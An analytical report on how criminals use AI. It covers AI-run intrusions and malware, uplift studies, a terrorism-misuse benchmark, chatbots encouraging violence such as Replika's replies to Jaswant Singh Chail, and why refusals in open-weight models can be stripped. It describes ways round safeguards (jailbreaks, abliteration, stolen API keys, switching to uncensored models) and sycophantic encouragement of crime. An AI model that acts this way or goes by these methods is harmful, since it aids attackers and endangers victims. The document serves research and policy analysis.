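Someone who can download an uncensored model has little reason to pay a stranger for one. Two security companies say that criminals have concluded this. *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Antipov, 2026) summarises, in Russian, a 2026 report by the first company, ReliaQuest. The report found that the safeguards on leading closed models interrupt attacks halfway and that attackers can't reliably get around them, so attackers are turning to uncensored open models that they run themselves, including versions of Qwen and Mistral. These models give worse answers but behave more predictably, and no provider can end the session.

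Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a "profound operational shift" in the first half of the year. Flashpoint argues that criminals used to develop AI tools together and ask for help in public, but now have the skill to run unrestricted models privately. The company counted more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes, but gives no figure for how many criminals have switched to running models on their own machines.

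Monitoring forums and chat channels also seems unlikely to show whether criminals have moved to running models privately. If they stop asking for help in public, they may have learned to do so, but they may also have lost interest or gone back to ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues also saw discussion of criminal chatbots fall, and found that talk of jailbreaking mainstream models had largely replaced it. Another reason to want figures from Flashpoint is that it sells intelligence about these communities and recommends more of it in the same report.

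The forum study partly supports the claim that criminals are shifting to open models. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for closed models had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open models, where a known jailbreak keeps working because nobody can update a copy on someone else's machine. But members also found that these models were slower and weaker and needed powerful hardware, and the clearest shift in 2026 was to Claude, a closed model.

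The hackers in the Talos logs also used mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). I give this little weight as evidence against a shift, because the logs came largely from applications that people normally use with closed models. One attacker did switch to an uncensored model, after a long attempt to get a model with safeguards to probe cryptocurrency apps ended in refusal. The uncensored model did the work quickly, and Talos reports that his agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users from at least one app. An uncensored model can therefore be good enough for a real crime, but this case doesn't show how often criminals switch to one.

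Uncensored models are easy to get. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Hugging Face website hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Hobbyists, researchers and security staff also download such models, so their availability is very weak evidence of how much criminals use them.

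Criminals who run a model on their own computers leave few traces. No company sees their requests, and the malware they produce usually doesn't show which model wrote it. Investigators may find out if they seize the computer, or if the criminal exposes his files by mistake or talks about it. If half of all criminals who use AI had moved to their own machines by the middle of 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports could look the same as they do now, because each company sees only the people who still use its models.

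The forum study is some evidence against a move on that scale, at least among the people who post there, because they discuss their tools at length and would probably have mentioned it. I suspect that a minority of criminals now run open-weight models for requests that closed models refuse, and that many of them still use closed models for everything else. The forum data end in July 2026, weeks after the release of GLM-5.2, so they show little about how criminals have responded to the stronger open models.

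## What have AI-assisted attacks achieved, and how much did the AI add?

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with the AI and what the same person could do without it, using a search engine, free hacking tools or a kit bought from another criminal. It is small for the account script, because a few minutes of searching turns up operating-system commands that do the same thing, but it could be very large for a program that would otherwise take its author half a year to write.

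### Measuring uplift

To measure how much AI adds to an attack, researchers randomly assign similar people to work with or without it, give everyone the same target, time and other tools, and compare how far each group gets. They use separate groups because someone repeating an attack would already have learned from the first attempt. If the group without AI also lacks a search engine or ready-made tools, the result overstates what the AI added, because those tools would have been available anyway. A fully realistic comparison would let both groups buy stolen passwords and rent malware, as criminals do, but this is hard to arrange lawfully.

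How much the AI adds also depends on what the researchers count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI raises a beginner's chance of breaking into a company from 1% to 4%. It leaves an expert's chance at 50% but cuts the time each attack takes from ten days to two. The beginner is four times as likely to succeed but still fails 96% of the time. In ten days the expert can attack five companies instead of one, and can expect 2.5 break-ins instead of 0.5, a gain of two. A hundred beginners who each try once can expect four break-ins in total instead of one, a gain of three.

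Reports of real attacks rarely compare what attackers did with AI to what they could have done without it. Many give the share of the work that the AI did, but this doesn't measure how much the AI added, because an AI can write every line of a program that its user could have downloaded.

### Two campaigns run with Claude Code

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal directed the campaign and gave Claude standing instructions. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped with the break-ins, picked out files worth taking, read the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The report draws on Anthropic's own records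 of the account, which are good evidence of what Claude did but not of what the victims paid.

Gangs extorted companies this way long before chatbots, usually by dividing the work among several people. In this case, one person seems to have done the work of a small team. No one knows how many of the 17 targets the same person could have attacked without Claude.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Guru and colleagues write that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. People chose the targets, connected Claude to existing security-testing programs, and approved a few important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated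 that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

State-backed groups used trained staff to carry out this kind of espionage before they had AI agents. GTG-1002 relied largely on existing tools, so Claude probably let it attack more targets at once with fewer people rather than giving it a new kind of attack.

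### Malware written in a week

VoidLink is malware for Linux machines, including cloud servers, with more than 30 add-on modules for use after a break-in. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), the security researchers who examined it initially thought a coordinated team had spent months on it. Files the developer accidentally exposed later showed that one person had made it with a commercial AI programming tool. The developer set the goals and limits. The AI drew up a plan for three imaginary teams, then wrote and tested the code in stages while the developer reviewed the results. A working version was ready about a week after development began, and the code ran to more than 88,000 lines.

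Check Point Research estimates that the job would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. Nobody timed real programmers on the same task, so the saving could be smaller. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the AI saved the developer months.

The developer also knew a great deal about security and worked in a disciplined way. According to Check Point Research, most people on criminal forums instead ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine, and produce fairly unsophisticated results.

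The harm is harder to establish. According to HackerNoob.tips, a small security website, Cisco Talos reported in February 2026 that a group had used VoidLink against technology and financial companies.

The finished malware contained no sign that AI had helped make it. Other developers may have used AI just as heavily but protected their files better, so the known cases may underrepresent skilled users.

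### A small script and a small botnet

The security company Huntress recovered a much more modest piece of AI-written code from an intrusion on 3 June 2026. It was similar to the account script but more elaborate. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), it listed the users, computers and groups on a company's network and put them into spreadsheets and a report. Its title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions had faults.

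Huntress inferred the AI's role from the style of the script, which contained a placeholder server name, several backup methods for the same task and unnecessarily colourful output. A person could write such a script, so this is weaker evidence than a log of requests to the AI.

The attacker had logged in with stolen credentials and later copied data out with legitimate cloud software. The intrusion would probably have gone much the same way without the AI, because free tools for mapping networks are easy to find. The one advantage of a freshly written script was that antivirus software that looks for known files wouldn't recognise it.

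*Six Minutes to Compromise*, by the research team at the security company TrendAI, describes how a Russian-speaking man ran a botnet using Google's Gemini command-line tool, a programming agent. A botnet is a group of captured computers under one person's control. He controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and reached the clinic's database. He had accidentally exposed some 200 logs of his Gemini sessions, covering a month in spring 2026. He typed what he wanted in Russian, and Gemini wrote the code, set up the server, passed his orders to the computers and repaired most faults.

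The title makes the AI's work look more impressive than it was. The six minutes cover only the time Gemini took to set up a new control server, and at first none of the clinic's computers connected to it. Judging by the log times, the whole botnet was back two hours and forty minutes after the attacker gave his instruction, which is still quick. That time included a break he took, and he had to shut down the old server himself.

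TrendAI credits Gemini with all of the coding, 80% of the design and 89% of the words in the logs. It estimates that an experienced developer could have written the malware in a day. The attacker, whom TrendAI calls low-skilled, might not have been able to write it without Gemini, although he already controlled the computers through an older setup. When he asked for a program that would spread by itself, Gemini refused and he moved on to other tasks.

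His wider operation was not very profitable. TrendAI's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reports that he cracked 29 website administrators' accounts, infiltrated at least one company and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. His planned cryptocurrency fraud, aimed at the roughly 17,000 followers of a fake American patriot on the messaging service Telegram, made no meaningful money.

### Attacks with less human direction

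Later in 2026, investigators began to describe attacks in which people did less of the work. ITPro reports a case from Google's researchers in which a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud servers and used them to run a group of AI agents. The criminal used a programming chatbot, a simple request and a prepared set of instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

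In November, Google described what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The system watched widely used software for security fixes, inferred the flaw behind each fix, wrote an exploit and used it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). It combined leading models with models running on machines the attackers controlled. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education as targets. The system worked fast but left plenty of evidence for investigators. But people had built the system and given it access to the models.

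Exploits produced quickly may not work. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

Investigators can find it hard to tell how much of an attack an AI directed, because a rapid series of commands may come from an agent or from a prewritten script. Microsoft attributes an attack involving ConnectWise, a maker of remote-management software, to an AI agent. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports data consistent with Microsoft's attribution, but describes scripted tools that an operator steered. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes a ransomware attack in which some parts pointed to a person at the keyboard and others to an agent.

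### Malware that consults a model while running

Some malware contacts an AI model by itself after reaching a victim's computer. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, first found a program that used AI in this way to change its own behaviour. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a later one called HONESTCUE.

The malware HONESTCUE uses Gemini to write part of its code after it reaches a victim's computer. It then runs that code, which downloads and starts another piece of malware. Antivirus software that scans HONESTCUE beforehand can't detect this code because it hasn't been written yet. The request gives little reason for a refusal, since legitimate installers also download and start programs. Google did not connect HONESTCUE to any known group and suspects that one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing it.

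CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that Cisco Talos found in 2026, also uses AI models to choose its actions. Most malware of this type receives commands from a server that the attacker runs. CLOSEDQUORUM instead queries up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and takes the action with the most votes (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Talos traced the developer to forum posts about payment-card fraud but has not confirmed any use of the malware against a victim. The public version lacked working access keys, so the researchers never saw the whole system run.

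With this design, the attacker doesn't need a control server that police could find and seize. The malware can also keep working when the attacker is away, and on many networks a connection to a well-known AI company looks ordinary. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) notes that CLOSEDQUORUM can continue when one of the four services is unavailable. Having several services would presumably also help if one model refused a request.

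But this makes the attacker depend on companies that want to stop him. Each request needs an access key tied to an account. If the company identifies the key, it can cancel it, and every copy of the malware that relies on that key can no longer get code or decisions from the model. The company's records may also reveal which machines sent the requests. Defenders can flag any computer that contacts an AI service it has no reason to use, and Talos has built a tool that searches malware files for signs of such connections. Attackers can reduce their risk by using stolen keys. The man with the dental clinic's computers had 73 Gemini keys that were probably stolen.

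An open-weight model doesn't necessarily remove this dependence. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team linked malware called LAMEHUG to a phishing campaign. The malware used an open-weight Qwen model but, as TechSpot reports, reached it through Hugging Face's hosted service. The attackers could have run the model on their own server, but police could then have seized that server. They could also have packed the model into the malware, but capable models are so large and need so much computing power that victims would probably notice.

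Malware of this kind remains rare. Fetterman expected a boom after LAMEHUG, but about a year later he counted roughly nine named families, some of them researchers' demonstrations. His tool has since found about 20 more samples. An ordinary list of instructions is often enough to steal passwords and doesn't need a connection to a model, which may be why few attackers have used this kind of malware.

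### People with little training in court

Criminal cases can reveal more about a malware author's background than the malware itself can, because police question suspects and search their devices. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a 25-year-old man with no background in computing a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years, for making malware with several chatbots. He hid his purpose from the chatbots and combined their answers into a program meant to lock files and demand payment, but police reported no damage from it. Criminals could already rent finished ransomware, so the chatbots mostly saved him the money and contacts he would have needed to rent it.

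Later Japanese cases involve teenagers and real victims. In February 2025 police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program for breaking into customers' accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. In December 2025 they arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of about seven million customer records from a chain of internet cafés, also allegedly with ChatGPT's help. He had reportedly taught himself to program as a child and won a prize in a security contest, so a suspect's age is a poor guide to skill.

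A conviction for making malware can prove that an untrained person successfully used a chatbot to produce the program. But how much the AI added may still be unknown, because courts don't have to decide what the defendant could have done without it.

### Controlled studies

The study closest to the ideal comparison was a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND wanted to learn about attackers below expert level. Its report, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, describes how 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. RAND randomly assigned half the participants to work with AI tools and half to work without them.

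In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) summarise the result: participants generally struggled even with AI, the uplift was statistically insignificant, and those with AI almost never solved the harder challenges.

A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, if 30% of people complete a single pass-or-fail task without AI, a trial with 78 people on each side would have an 80% chance of detecting the AI's effect only if AI raised that share to about 52%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge uplift from the tools of 2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The failures on the harder challenges are more informative, because if AI had made novices competent, at least some of them should have succeeded.

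In a much more worrying follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans and found that the capabilities available in April 2026 put attack skills within reach of far more people than the 2025 models had, including people without special expertise. If an agent can complete a task alone, a beginner may only have to start it. But the comparison did not measure uplift directly. A beginner still has to get an agent that will cooperate, point it at a target, notice when it has gone wrong and make money from the access it gains.

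In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 participants for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to use a programming agent running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours, the same attack machine and the same practice network. Participants earned points for each weakness they proved, with more points for serious ones.

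| Result | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with a finding inside the internal network | 13 | 3 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| People who attacked something off limits | 15 | 2 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. AI helped most with getting past the outer part of the network. The three people who managed this without AI then found weaknesses on about as many machines as the thirteen who did so with AI (8.00 against 7.77 on average), though those three were probably the most skilled of their group. The AI also benefited from human help. The same agent working alone scored 76, above the average of both groups, but never got into the internal network.

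The effect is large, and the researchers obtained it with a model they had picked partly because it seldom refused authorised testing. They did not compare beginners with experts, so the study doesn't show who gains most. The attacks on forbidden targets also matter outside legitimate testing, because a criminal's agent could damage systems its user never meant to attack.

Competition results suggest that experts gain more from AI than novices do. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookites* (2026) reports on a three-day contest with 36 challenges. Hack The Box, the training company that ran it, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams did considerably better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams were not assigned at random, so those that chose AI may have differed in other ways, and weak teams may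 have turned to it because they were stuck.

One small study had more promising results for beginners. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a systems engineer with no hacking experience used an AI agent to solve four of five challenges from an earlier contest. Only a quarter of the earlier contestants had solved the one she failed. But she was the researcher herself, already knew a good deal about computers, and did not attempt similar challenges without the agent.

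### Faster experts or newly capable beginners?

VoidLink and GTG-1002 support the view that AI mainly speeds up skilled people. In both cases, people with considerable expertise decided what to build or attack, and the AI did most of the labour. The competition results and RAND's first trial also fit this view, as do the prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' machines. In those logs, skilled users got much better results than less skilled ones from the same kinds of tools.

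None of the cases above clearly shows an unskilled person using AI to carry out a serious attack that was previously beyond them, without buying the means from an expert. The best examples of AI letting unskilled people act alone are the botnet operator and the man convicted in Tokyo. Chatbots supplied programming that neither man seems to have been able to do himself, but one made malware with no known victims, and the other made little money despite a great deal of activity.

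The sources disagree partly because the evidence that beginners gain little comes mostly from tools available up to early 2026, and the agents have improved a lot since. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Months earlier, OpenAI had found no sign that its models gave attackers new capabilities.

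The automated attacks on French websites don't fit either view neatly. Building that system probably took skill, but running a copy might take very little. If its builders share or sell it, beginners could launch attacks they lack the skill to develop, much as they already do with rented ransomware. TrendAI expects the botnet operator's instructions to spread in the same way, because they fit into three short text files that another agent could follow.

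For attacks up to the end of 2025, the evidence suggests that AI mostly made capable people faster. It's less clear whether this is still true in late 2026, because nobody has published a randomised trial of beginners using the current agents. The most direct test would be to repeat RAND's first trial with those agents and give both groups ready-made tools.

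## How do chatbots come to encourage or assist other crimes?

Suppose a man plans to cheat an elderly neighbour out of her savings. A chatbot could assist him by explaining how such frauds usually work or by writing the letters he sends her. It could also encourage him by agreeing that she will never miss the money.

Hackers mostly want information and code from a chatbot, but in cases of stalking and violence, its encouragement matters more. Encouragement is also the hardest kind of help to block, because a classifier can look for instructions on making a weapon, but encouragement may be a few kind words that would be harmless in almost any other conversation.

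### What two scam networks had ChatGPT do

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes two networks, both very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for fraud. One ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its victims paid increasing amounts for a series of "missions" that were supposed to lead to a date.

| Stage | What OpenAI's models did | What the scammers did by other means |
|---|---|---|
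| Finding victims | Wrote advertisements, designed a logo | Bought social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining |
| Winning trust | Wrote and translated romantic messages, partly through an automated chatbot | Moved the conversation to Telegram, ran fake dating platforms |
| Taking money | Wrote messages pressing victims to pay | Collected bank transfers and digital payments, then blocked the victims |
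| Running the business | Translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, wrote daily reports on each victim | Employed separate teams for finding, receiving and handling victims |

The other network posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. The scammers used ChatGPT to write publicity for at least six fake law firms and to produce false bar membership cards, but most often to translate messages to and from victims. They ran the websites themselves, including one that imitated the FBI's internet crime centre, and took payment in cryptocurrency.

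Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and a gang with enough translators could have run either operation. ChatGPT did some of the translation and probably made it easier for Chinese-speaking managers to cheat people in other languages. Based on fragmentary evidence from the scams it has disrupted, OpenAI thinks that the way scammers reach victims, such as through targeted ads, contributes significantly to their success however much AI they use. The dating network's own messages suggest that it made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

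A request to translate a love letter looks the same whether or not it comes from a scammer, so training chatbots to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent most of this work. Other activity on the account can reveal more. For example, one user in the dating network gave his occupation as "scammer" when he asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

### What models tell people who plan violence

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, has tested how readily models help with attacks. For the July 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were abliterated, meaning someone had edited their weights to stop them refusing, and the testers compared these with the ordinary versions.

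The organisation lists 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 of them. Each test consisted of one question and one answer, without a jailbreak or a second attempt. The testers asked for the same content in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and while claiming to be researchers.

They scored willingness and usefulness separately. For willingness, they recorded whether a model refused, complied, or warned about the danger but supplied the content anyway. For usefulness, they had an AI agent search the web for what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, and graded how much the model's answer added to that.

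The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15%, they gave a warning and then provided the content anyway, so counting warnings as refusals would make the models look considerably safer than they were. About a third of all answers would have helped someone more than a web search could in building weapons or planning mass killings.

The two abliterated models, which had been modified to remove their refusal behavior, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The other 25 models fully refused about 61% on average, assuming each was tested on the same number of requests. Among models with their refusal training intact, open-weight models were not consistently less safe than closed ones. The two ranked safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight.

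Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The models had no way to check the claim, as with requests for exploits. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. The difference may be partly because journalists and people hiding from violent partners have good reason to ask how to avoid detection.

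Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds because a persistent user would get more out of the models. That is plausible, but the figures only cover what the models will answer. Nobody tested whether a person could carry out the advice, so the figures don't show that a third of would-be attackers would become more dangerous. The organisation also argues that small nudges add up over a long exchange, for example when a chatbot helps someone overcome a doubt, but a test with one question per conversation can't measure that.

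### Where encouragement comes from

Encouragement can come from training meant to make a chatbot pleasant to use. That training relies on the preferences of human raters, who tend to favor answers that agree with them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found that five leading chatbots often told users what they seemed to want to hear. In the human ratings they examined, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

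In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and that this had helped weaken the part of the reward that kept flattery in check.

Role-play can have a similar result. When a user or an app gives the model a character, the model writes what that character would plausibly say next. A devoted girlfriend in a story usually supports her partner, so a model playing one may support a user's real plan as if it were part of the story. Deshpande and colleagues showed in 2023 that giving ChatGPT a persona could make its output up to six times as toxic. The study measured offensive language, not help with crime, but it does show that a character can override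 a model's usual politeness. Companion apps sell such characters, and one app, Replika, described its product as "Always on your side", according to NZ Herald.

Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation goes on. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT first refers a suicidal user to a helpline but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. Because a model writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, it will probably produce another sympathetic reply after weeks of them.

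### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle met Jaswant Singh Chail, a masked 19-year-old with a loaded crossbow, who said he was there to kill the Queen. Chail later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) covers his exchanges with a chatbot in some detail.

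Chail joined Replika on 2 December 2021 and created a companion called Sarai. Three days later he told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Star Wars fan encouraged to kill late Queen by AI chatbot jailed*, the prosecutor read out its reply, "I'm impressed". On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and Sarai answered, "That's very wise", according to The New Daily (2023). On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai replied it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

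Not all of Sarai's replies encouraged him. On 11 December it told him that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. It also contradicted itself about what it was, calling itself "a robot through and through" one day and insisting the next that their love was real. Such contradictions are to be expected from a model that fits each reply to the user's latest message.

Hilliard found that Chail had conceived of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and did not treat the chatbot as the origin of the plan. Chail had applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow about three weeks before he joined Replika.

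The judge considered the chatbot in assessing Chail's state of mind. He accepted that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas, and gave weight to Chail's idea of his purpose, his identification with a villain modelled on *Star Wars*, and his belief that through the chatbot he could communicate with a being he would join after death. Chail's mental disorder reduced the term for the Treason Act offence from six years and eight months to five and a half years, before a further reduction for the guilty plea. The total sentence was nine years' custody, beginning in a secure hospital, with five more years on licence.

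Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic both thought the chatbot could have strengthened his intentions. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal man was particularly vulnerable to such encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought the supportive replies may have reinforced what Chail already meant to do. Hilliard made no finding on whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot's replies.

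### Allegations and findings in 2025 and 2026

Brett Dadig, a Pennsylvania man who stalked 11 women, many of whom he had met at gyms, pleaded guilty in March 2026. The indictment described how he relied on a chatbot's advice, according to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026). Court Watch reports that prosecutors alleged ChatGPT had encouraged him to continue his threatening podcast and to visit more gyms to find women. But Ward (2025) points out in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that Dadig himself claimed the chatbot had encouraged the harassment, and he had an obvious reason to share the blame.

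Dadig's lawyer offered another explanation, telling the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder and was severely ill at the time, according to TribLive. In October a judge sentenced Dadig to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "inexcusable", as WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports. The conviction establishes that he stalked the women, but not that he would have stopped, or stalked fewer of them, without ChatGPT.

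Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of contributing to killings, but none described here has led to a finding that it did. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June, but she opened another. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of her conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge withheld exchanges containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons. This gives some support to the claim that ChatGPT supplied information, but the order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

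A widow says that ChatGPT helped plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A survivor filed a separate suit in August 2026. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a personalised plan for murdering him.

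### When do a chatbot's words change what someone does?

A chatbot helps cause a crime if, without it, the person would not have committed the crime, or would have committed it later, less often or less successfully. The conversation log alone rarely establishes this, because people tell chatbots about plans they have already made, and an encouraging reply looks the same in the log whether or not it influenced them.

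Counting the attackers who used a chatbot doesn't show whether chatbots make attacks more likely. If a quarter of young men discuss their plans with a chatbot, about a quarter of young male attackers will have done so even if chatbots have no effect. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant, with more than 70 deaths linked to them. Some of those deaths might not have happened without the AI, but we can't tell how many from the count.

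The order of events is better evidence. Chail had his plan and his crossbow before he started talking to Sarai, so Sarai cannot have given him the idea. It may have affected the timing, since he booked his train to Windsor the same day it reassured him about going early, although Hilliard doesn't say which came first. Sarai may also have made dying seem more attractive, since Chail told Dr Brown that joining it in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

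The clearest sign that the chatbot influenced Chail is that he gave up. He told police that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that he abandoned his plan for this reason. If Sarai's words could help stop him, they could also have helped him get that far. Both conclusions depend heavily on Chail's own account, and he had lost touch with reality.

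Some conversations seem mainly to record what the user intends to do. A former Goldman Sachs analyst received eight years' probation after OpenAI reported his ChatGPT conversations about threats against his former girlfriend, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026). Those conversations were useful as a warning, whatever part the chatbot's replies had played.

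A refusal can also show how little the user needed the model. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. A chatbot's contribution is easier to replace for a large organisation with hundreds of staff than for a lonely person, who may have nobody else who approves of the plan.

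Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot's encouragement leads to violence, but they have tested its effect on ordinary quarrels. Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. These people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, and they rated the flattering answers as better. The experiments are weak evidence about crime because they measured intentions after brief contact. But they show that agreement can push people further in a direction they already lean, and that users may prefer chatbots that agree with them.

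The Tumbler Ridge logs due for release on 8 December may show which plans the attacker described as settled and which she changed after ChatGPT replied.

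## Why are open-weight models harder to safeguard once customised?

OpenAI could ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, and a judge could order the release of her conversations, because ChatGPT runs on machines that OpenAI controls. If she had used an open-weight model on her own computer, there would have been no account to ban, and the only record of the conversations would have been on that computer. Refusal training is the only one of the developer's protections that comes with the download, and users can deliberately remove it or accidentally weaken it.

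### What downloading does to each protection

A developer can publish a classifier together with the weights, but the classifier is a separate program, and whoever runs the model decides whether to run it too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes switching it off as trivial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees, but adds that classifiers still help against accidents and unskilled users, and give companies something to build into their products. A ransomware gang will switch the classifier off, but a school that sets up a homework chatbot will probably leave it on.

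Developers can't monitor how people use a downloaded model. It can run without an internet connection, as WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains, so the requests never reach the developer. The developer therefore can't notice that someone is splitting an attack into harmless-looking parts, or warn the police about a threat.

A company can ban a user who depends on its service, but someone who has the weights can run the model without it. The licence may forbid criminal use, but to enforce it the developer would have to learn about the crime and then find the criminal. Responsibility is also harder to establish because, as Casper and colleagues note, open-weight models are often modified and republished many times, sometimes in several countries, before one causes harm.

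Fixes to an open-weight model reach only the people who install them. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it could switch ChatGPT back to an older version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in that model, it could publish a better version, but a criminal who benefited from the flaw would keep the old one. Old copies can also endanger other models. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

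The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. But anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and put it online elsewhere.

Companies that host open-weight models for others can restore some of these protections, and they rarely offer uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a major service in October 2025. People who want an uncensored model therefore mostly have to run it themselves.

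### Why users can remove refusals and keep the abilities

Refusal training comes after a model has learned to program, so it mostly changes how the model uses that ability. A model that refuses to write an account-management script for someone who says they are an intruder is still capable of writing it, because it writes the same script for administrators.

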